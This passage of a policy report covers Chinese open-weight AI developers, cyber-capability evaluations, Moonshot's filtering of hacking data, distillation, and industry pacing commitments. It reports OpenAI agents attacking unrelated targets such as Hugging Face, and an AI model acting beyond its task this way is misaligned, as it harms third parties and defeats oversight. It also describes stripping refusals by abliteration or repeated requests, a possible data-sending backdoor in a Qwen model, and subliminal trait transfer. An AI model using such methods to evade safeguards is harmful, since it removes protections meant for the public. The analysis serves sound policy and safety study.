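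Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. That network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had initial access. Moonshot released the weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The joint test had given Moonshot an argument for the release, because Kimi K3 performed well below models already on the market. However, those models have safeguards that their developers control.

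### How far to trust the testers

In the American tests of safeguards, CAISI ran the closed models with their developers' filters on and the open-weight models on its own servers with no filters added. That comparison is fair for an attacker with a copy of the weights, who would have the same setup, but not for Z.ai's own service, which may have protections that CAISI didn't test. Moonshot's service does have a filter, according to *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a one-person audit. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 on that service with the filter active, and on another company's service from the published weights without a filter. Agarwal also turned off the model's reasoning in the second test, so any difference in results can't be attributed to the filter alone.

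CAISI's tests may also overstate the safety of the open-weight models, because the testers used only prompts, while anyone who has the weights can alter the model itself.

Political interests could affect what the government measures and publishes. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to chips. Its evaluations cover political censorship as well as dangerous skills. It found that the answers of Moonshot's K2 Thinking were heavily censored in Chinese and fairly lightly censored in English, which is useful to know but has little to do with catastrophic risk. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment and recommends building an American alternative. In this environment, CAISI has an incentive to choose comparisons that favour American companies. However, its report on GLM-5.2 contains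 several findings in Z.ai's favour, and anyone with enough chips can download the model and repeat the public tests.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, gave no company better than a C+ in its December 2025 index. None of the followers it graded, which included Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, got better than a D. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists know how to control it, so bad grades help its case. The graders also rely heavily on public documents, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. For the same reason, the index repeats much of what SemiAnalysis counted, so the two findings aren't independent.

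### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test case for what a follower will give up for safety. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open-weight release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

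Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal with an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to get its own code to run on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81.0%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33, according to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

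So the removal cancelled 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. This slightly understates the effect, because a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to score higher. Comparing the odds of solving a task corrects for this, and those odds were about 1 to 2 for Kimi K3, 4.3 to 1 for the released model and 9.5 to 1 for the unfiltered one. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, the released model gained about 375 points over Kimi K3 and would have gained about 515 without the removal. By that measure, Moonshot gave up a little more than a quarter of the gain.

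For an attacker, the difference may be smaller still. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the released model succeeds on about 42% of single attempts and the unfiltered one on about 54%. Four or five attempts with the released model would then succeed about as often as three with the unfiltered one. This estimate favors the attacker, because real tasks vary in difficulty and some may be beyond the released model however often it tries. Even so, a modest amount of extra computing might make up for most of the capability Moonshot's filtering removed.

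The effect was probably small because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs. Moonshot's explanation was that better programming data had improved the model's cyber skills in general. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so removing data from the later stages of training couldn't take away what Kimi K3 had already learned.

Removal might work better for biology, where more depends on knowing particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of a small model's training data from the start. The model resisted 300 million tokens of later training on the subject and was not noticeably worse at anything else. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with a search engine can often find such information itself.

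Moonshot's published comparison doesn't include a test of whether further training can restore the skill. Anyone with the weights can train the model on hacking tasks, and its score after that training would be more relevant to the danger than the 81.0% score. OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as good as they could make it at biology and cyberattacks, and it still performed below OpenAI's closed o3. Moonshot has enough compute to do the same, since the test needs far less than the original training.

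Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on its cyber tests and noted that, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. Moonshot had therefore put real effort into one safeguard but apparently very little into refusals. That may be sensible for an open-weight developer, because users can remove refusals, but they would still hinder people who don't know how to remove them.

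The case is fairly strong evidence of willingness to make sacrifices for safety. No law at the time required Moonshot to cut the data, and paying customers want the affected skill for defending their own systems. Moonshot also published the comparison with the unfiltered version, which makes its safeguard look weak. But it kept first place among open-weight models despite the sacrifice, and it released the weights even though the skill had more than doubled.

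Moonshot's stated rule explains the decision. The company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Because the rule is relative to other models, it sets no fixed limit on how dangerous a released model can be. It permits a more dangerous open-weight model once the leading labs have released one that is equally dangerous, and it treats a closed model with filters as equivalent to open weights that anyone can alter.

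Other developers took similar steps at about the same time. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, and that Tencent reduced the cyber skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. The proposal, which China's Ministry of Commerce made in October, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws.

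Moonshot announced its cuts to training data about a week after the proposal appeared. Removing data and retraining the model takes longer than a week, so the work probably began earlier, though the company may have known the proposal was coming. Z.ai's reviews came two months before the proposal. Regulation therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the cluster of announcements in October and November suggests that companies were preparing for a rule, much as xAI did in California.

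### Whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude and argued that the resulting models were unlikely to keep Claude's protections. This is plausible given how distillation works. A model trained on Claude's answers can't learn Claude's filters from them, because the filters are separate programs on Anthropic's servers. It could learn to refuse, but only from examples of refusals, which a developer collecting worked solutions has good reason to discard.

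Experiments suggest that distillation can also weaken the student's existing safety training, even when nobody is trying to make the model less safe. The Shanghai team's model did worse on one safety test after training on mathematical solutions alone. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found that they performed worse on safety than the original models, which another developer had trained for safety.

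Some traits pass to a student model without appearing in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy came to prefer owls too, and harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, as Claude and Kimi do, so caution probably doesn't spread to followers' models by this route.

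A follower can add safety training after distillation, so copying doesn't determine how safe the finished model will be. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, although Anthropic accuses its developer of collecting Claude's answers around the time of the model's release. Anthropic is right that copying alone leaves safety work to be done. Whether followers do that work depends on their priorities, and the results for attack tasks and biology suggest that they do only part of it.

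A leader's filters might also protect the public indirectly, by keeping dangerous skills out of the text that followers collect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain a lot of programming and very little hacking. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and such protection could be brief. About three months after Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had raised the score from 33 to 81 with K3.1 Pro, through its own additional training and without using hacking data.

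### Safeguards after the weights are public

As AISI points out, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to filter every request, ban users, repair a broken safeguard or withdraw the model. Companies that host the model may add their own filters. Copies already downloaded keep working even if the developer deletes the weights from its website.

A model's refusals are built into its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals too, but they are easy to remove. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it without new training. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals, most of which came in reverse-engineering tasks, just by repeating the request a few times.

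Attackers do use these models. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. We can't tell from that number how many of the attacks would have failed without the model, and hackers who lose one tool usually have others.

Defenders of open weights reply that the same skills protect software. Moonshot argues that more organisations could inspect their own programs, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that a few companies shouldn't control the means of defence. This argument has some force because Anthropic has made its Mythos Preview model available only to selected organisations, so a hospital or small manufacturer outside that group can't use it to look for flaws. With an open-weight model, it could do so without sending its code to anybody. AISI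 lists that privacy among the benefits of open weights, along with safety research that requires access to the weights.

Open weights also allow outsiders to find problems that the developer missed. Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian developer, found that a small Qwen model, run offline, tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Security companies reproduced the behavior within weeks. Colville reports that none ruled out a deliberate backdoor, but each thought an accident in training more likely. Outsiders could establish this only because they could run the model as often as they liked and watch its network traffic. Alibaba can fix the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

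The argument from defence is most convincing for models that trail those that well-resourced defenders already have, because the defenders may already have fixed the most important flaws. It weakens as the lag shrinks. It also applies mainly to cyberattacks, where a defender can use the model to find a flaw and fix it. A model that helps someone design a pathogen doesn't give hospitals a comparable way to remove the weakness in advance.

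At a conference in Wuzhen in November, a DeepSeek researcher said that open release could amplify AI's safety problems and that the company was considering limits on some capabilities, but added that closed models also carry risks. In September, Z.ai and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI recommended removing dangerous training data. Moonshot's results showed the limits of that approach a month later.

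### Why some flagships are now closed

The safest thing an open-weight developer can do with a dangerous model is withhold its weights, and some followers have begun to withhold the weights of their best models. Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model in November 2026 without weights. Meta, once the most prominent advocate of open release, has kept Muse Spark closed since April. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company withholds weights for safety or to be the model's only seller.

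Revenue explains Alibaba's decision to keep models closed better than China's draft export rules do. The rules are a plausible reason, because they could restrict the overseas use of language models that the government considers "world-leading", and a company can't keep a freely downloadable file inside one country. But Alibaba was already keeping Qwen 3.6 Plus closed by the spring, months before the draft, and that model wasn't even the best in China. The House Homeland Security Committee, which isn't a neutral observer, sees a similar change among Chinese developers in general and says that "the monetization phase has begun".

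In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year before, he had argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because it didn't make its living by selling access to them. He may have been sincere both times. But by July 2025 Meta was also spending enormous sums on data centres and researchers, which gave it more reason to charge for its models.

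Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that protects its income. The licence puts commercial obligations on companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a certain amount, which earlier open licences didn't do. These obligations restrict competitors but do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to follow a licence.

Delays before the weights appear are just as hard to interpret. Moonshot planned to release the weights 11 days after launching Kimi K3 and 12 days after launching K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can run a first test in that time, but Moonshot is also the only company selling the model until the weights are out. The delay hardly grew, even though the second model was much better at hacking than the first. Moonshot announced the date in advance each time, and with Kimi K3 it kept to that date after two governments had reported that the model's safeguards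 did not stop it from attempting attacks.

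## What followers do when leaders slow down or loosen their rules

Moonshot says it decides whether to publish a model's weights partly by looking at which closed models are already on the market. Other followers' safety rules may also depend on what the leaders do, though less openly. If followers respond to leaders, a leader that slows down could slow the rest of the field, and one that drops a safeguard could weaken safety practice well beyond its own products. If they don't respond, a cautious leader mostly gives up its lead.

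### The argument against a pause, and the reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

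In his essay, Amodei also accepts a limit on slowing down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

For that to happen, followers must be able to keep advancing with nobody ahead of them, and the slowdown must not apply to them. A US law would bind Meta, Amazon and Thinking Machines as well as Anthropic, so the warning is mainly about Chinese developers.

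ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that these developers could not keep up their pace alone. It compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind another to face less wind. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind with copying and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

The second figure starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap, leaving a lead of six or seven months. Since 16 is four doublings, a law that halved the American labs' compute would set them back a little over three months, or about half of their present lead.

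Leaders can also slow down by keeping training at full speed but holding each new model back for longer. Suppose distillation puts followers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and leaders delay every release by six more months. Followers would then learn from each model six months later, so the gap between the leaders' and followers' best models, including unreleased ones, might not shrink at all. Both scenarios depend heavily on the value of distillation, for which ChinaTalk admits the evidence is scarce.

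The growth formula used earlier shows how both sides can be right about different followers. The table compares a pure copier (φ = 2, i = 0) with a follower that copies half as fast but also invents (φ = 1, i = 1.15). Both start four months behind a leader that grows at 2.3 a year. The leader then slows down permanently, and the table shows where each follower settles.

| Leader's new pace | Copier's level relative to leader | Copier's lag | Inventing follower's level | Inventing follower's lag |
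|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.47 | 4.0 months | 0.47 | 4.0 months |
| Three-quarters | 0.54 | 4.3 months | 0.63 | 3.2 months |
| Half | 0.63 | 4.7 months | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| Stopped | approaches 1 | – | passes the leader | – |

The inventing follower catches up with the leader in the long run if the leader slows to the follower's innovation rate i. When the leader moves at half pace, the follower reaches 80% of the leader's level after one year and 97% after three. The pure copier never catches up with a leader that is still advancing. Its level rises, but its lag in months grows slightly because a slower leader takes longer to make the same progress.

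Amodei's warning therefore applies to followers that invent faster than the slowed leader, and ChinaTalk's reply applies to those that invent more slowly. We can't tell which kind a follower is from its measured lag. The shortage of compute makes a high rate of invention (i) less likely for most Chinese developers, but a leader that stopped completely would stay safely ahead for long only if i were close to zero.

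Most safety rules slow a lab far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the American state laws, together with outside audits and chip tracking, would raise the cost of training by 1–2%. An American lab that could have trained a model ten times larger than its Chinese rival's could then train one about 9.8 times larger. If the frontier grows tenfold a year, a 2% loss sets a lab back about three days. So the argument against a pause is a poor reason to oppose rules like these, although the waiting periods that Amodei has since proposed would slow labs much more.

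### What Anthropic slowed

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are usually only a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

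Anthropic is using the time to strengthen security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved to this work from improving capabilities, and that over 100 more employees are moving. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay.

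Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during the wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. This limit would be the same kind of wait, but for 60 to 90 days.

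Two groups have estimated how much time these measures gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | What it postpones | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
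| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
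| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The pretraining delay has such a small effect because Anthropic continues its research during the delay. Lifland thinks the forecasting model's median of two to three days is slightly too low. The waits have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, but research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only a little worse. Each of these figures depends on the company keeping up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures also come from versions of the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

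Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would delay progress by at most 12 weeks.

Outsiders can't check the delay because, as techtrenches.dev's critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. But Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, so techtrenches.dev believes that the schedule did change.

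This delay was too short to show whether followers overtake a leader that pauses. OpenAI and Google were also still releasing models, and a follower can copy whichever lab is ahead.

Anthropic's earlier decision to keep Mythos from general release from February to June 2026 comes closer to a test. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. OpenAI, another leader, was best placed to benefit, since its GPT-5.5 brought a similar jump in cyber skill in April. No follower passed Anthropic in those months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was still far behind the American models at cyberattacks. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic kept working on its models in private, so followers were not competing with a leader that had stopped.

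### How rivals responded

The clearest response came from another leader, OpenAI. Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September 2026, committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment. Altman referred to Anthropic's commitment directly, so the cause of OpenAI's response is documented. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both companies have given evaluators less access than they promised.

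OpenAI replied to the November essay within hours. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as confidence in safety methods grew. They also revealed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause followed a series of security incidents, so OpenAI had its own reasons for it.

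Followers have said less. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Seventeen days after the essay, SpaceXAI and Meta signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The essay may have helped draw attention to the idea, but a government got the followers to sign, and President Trump had rejected the slowdown itself.

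In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development. Astral Codex Ten had expressed hope for a friendlier reaction. China has its own debate about whether it can put safety first, and American caution might help the people there who want more emphasis on safety. Combined with calls for tighter export controls, it might also weaken their position. Amodei wants a larger lead over China so that democracies can slow down, and Chinese officials have little reason to see that as an invitation to slow down too.

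Only their close timing connects the expected delays at Z.ai and Moonshot with Anthropic's delay. Reuters reported the two companies' delays four days before Anthropic's announcement, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) notes, and Reuters' sources gave other causes.

Companies that want to slow down together also face legal obstacles. Amodei wants an exemption from American competition law so that developers can coordinate, but Constantin notes that Europe has no authority that developers could ask for one. Mistral could therefore find it harder than an American follower to join a coordinated slowdown. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI progress. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, in a letter that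 thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

### What a lead is for

A leader that slows down uses up the lead that racing was supposed to build. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the winner of such a race would do next. If America built human-level AI a year before China, China would know that it can be done, have every reason to hurry, and be able to copy or steal much of the method. Gwern says America might use that year to sabotage Chinese projects, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes on them, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy very fast growth until Chinese systems arrive. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic plans, and thinks the easy ones would waste the lead.

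The challenge depends on followers catching up after the leader has won. They might never catch up if AI by then improved itself so fast that a year's lead kept growing. Many supporters of racing have this possibility in mind, and Gwern doesn't discuss it at length. But a leader that let its AI improve itself at full speed would be taking the risk that Amodei wants to avoid.

Amodei would answer Gwern that a lead gives developers time to make AI safe. He wants an extra year or two, but says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If followers kept up their pace, leaders who used their whole lead would gain at most a year, and usually less. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months would cover the lower end of his range, but only if the leaders stopped nearly all copying.

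The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so no plausible lead would be enough without an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In this plan, a lead helps mainly by making it safer for America to offer to stop first.

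Qian suspects that American policymakers would never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how large it should be. Evaluations had consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people kept citing China's electricity, researchers or data as signs that it was about to win. Qian argues that none of these would matter much during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but that doesn't make up for its shortage of chips.

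Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei treats a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger but doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, or why manufacturing and alliances would matter so little. A government that can't explain this can't tell how much of a lead it needs, and it will tend to keep whatever lead it has.

### Rules that depend on rivals

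Leaders' safety frameworks have taken careless rivals into account from the beginning. In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards catastrophe. Under the broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

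In its February 2025 framework, Google recommends some protections to the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

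Meta's framework of the same year had no such clause but could work in a similar way. Its highest threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it might no longer cover Meta's model once another company's model could do the same.

These clauses have a sensible rationale. A filter on a closed model doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who can download an equally capable model without one. The filter still stops people who don't know about the other model or can't run it, so dropping the filter would do some harm, but less than if the other model weren't available.

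Problems arise when followers have matching rules. Suppose a leader releases a closed model in January, with filters against cyberattacks. Under a rule like Moonshot's, a follower can publish open weights with the same capability in April, because it isn't extending the frontier. The leader can then argue that its filters no longer prevent much harm, and relax them. Each company has followed its own policy, yet within a few months the capability is available from both without controls. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process by requiring it to stay more protective than the follower, but a leader could meet that requirement with very little protection if the follower's open-weight model has no filters.

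Moonshot's rule could also limit Moonshot if the leaders stopped releasing models with stronger cyber skills. Once it had caught up, it would have to stop raising the cyber skills of its own open-weight models, though it could still offer a stronger model as a service. This is one of the few ways a follower's own policy would require it to hold back when a leader does, and it covers only cyberattacks.

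No leader appears to have invoked its clause so far, and the sequence from January to April is only an illustration.

### Dropped pledges and the reasons given

Several leaders have withdrawn promises outright. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge from its AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and a colleague explained the new principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. Two months later OpenAI's framework stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead, an explanation unrelated to competitors.

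Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when the third version of its framework dropped the promise to stop training stronger models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. The new framework separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Unlike the November delay, the company's June offer to slow down depended on every rival doing the same, a condition that techtrenches.dev thought would never be met.

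Kaplan's statement is good evidence that rivals influence a leader's rules, but he didn't say which rivals. OpenAI and Google were much closer to Anthropic than any open-weight developer was, so the pressure may have come entirely from other leaders. Google's reference to democracies suggests it had China in mind, but the reference is too general to link to any one follower.

The best-documented case of a follower influencing a leader is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Altman welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This fits the race model's prediction that a leader hurries when a follower gets close. It doesn't prove that OpenAI tested those models less, since a company can also release sooner by finishing its product work faster.

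The evidence that followers loosen their rules because leaders have done so is weaker. In June 2026, four months after Anthropic dropped its promise, xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonesty. The order of events suggests a link, but xAI gave no explanation that mentions Anthropic, and the two changes concern different risks. Meta narrowed its framework in March 2025 without announcing or explaining the change. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never published frameworks, so they can't have followed the leaders in loosening them.
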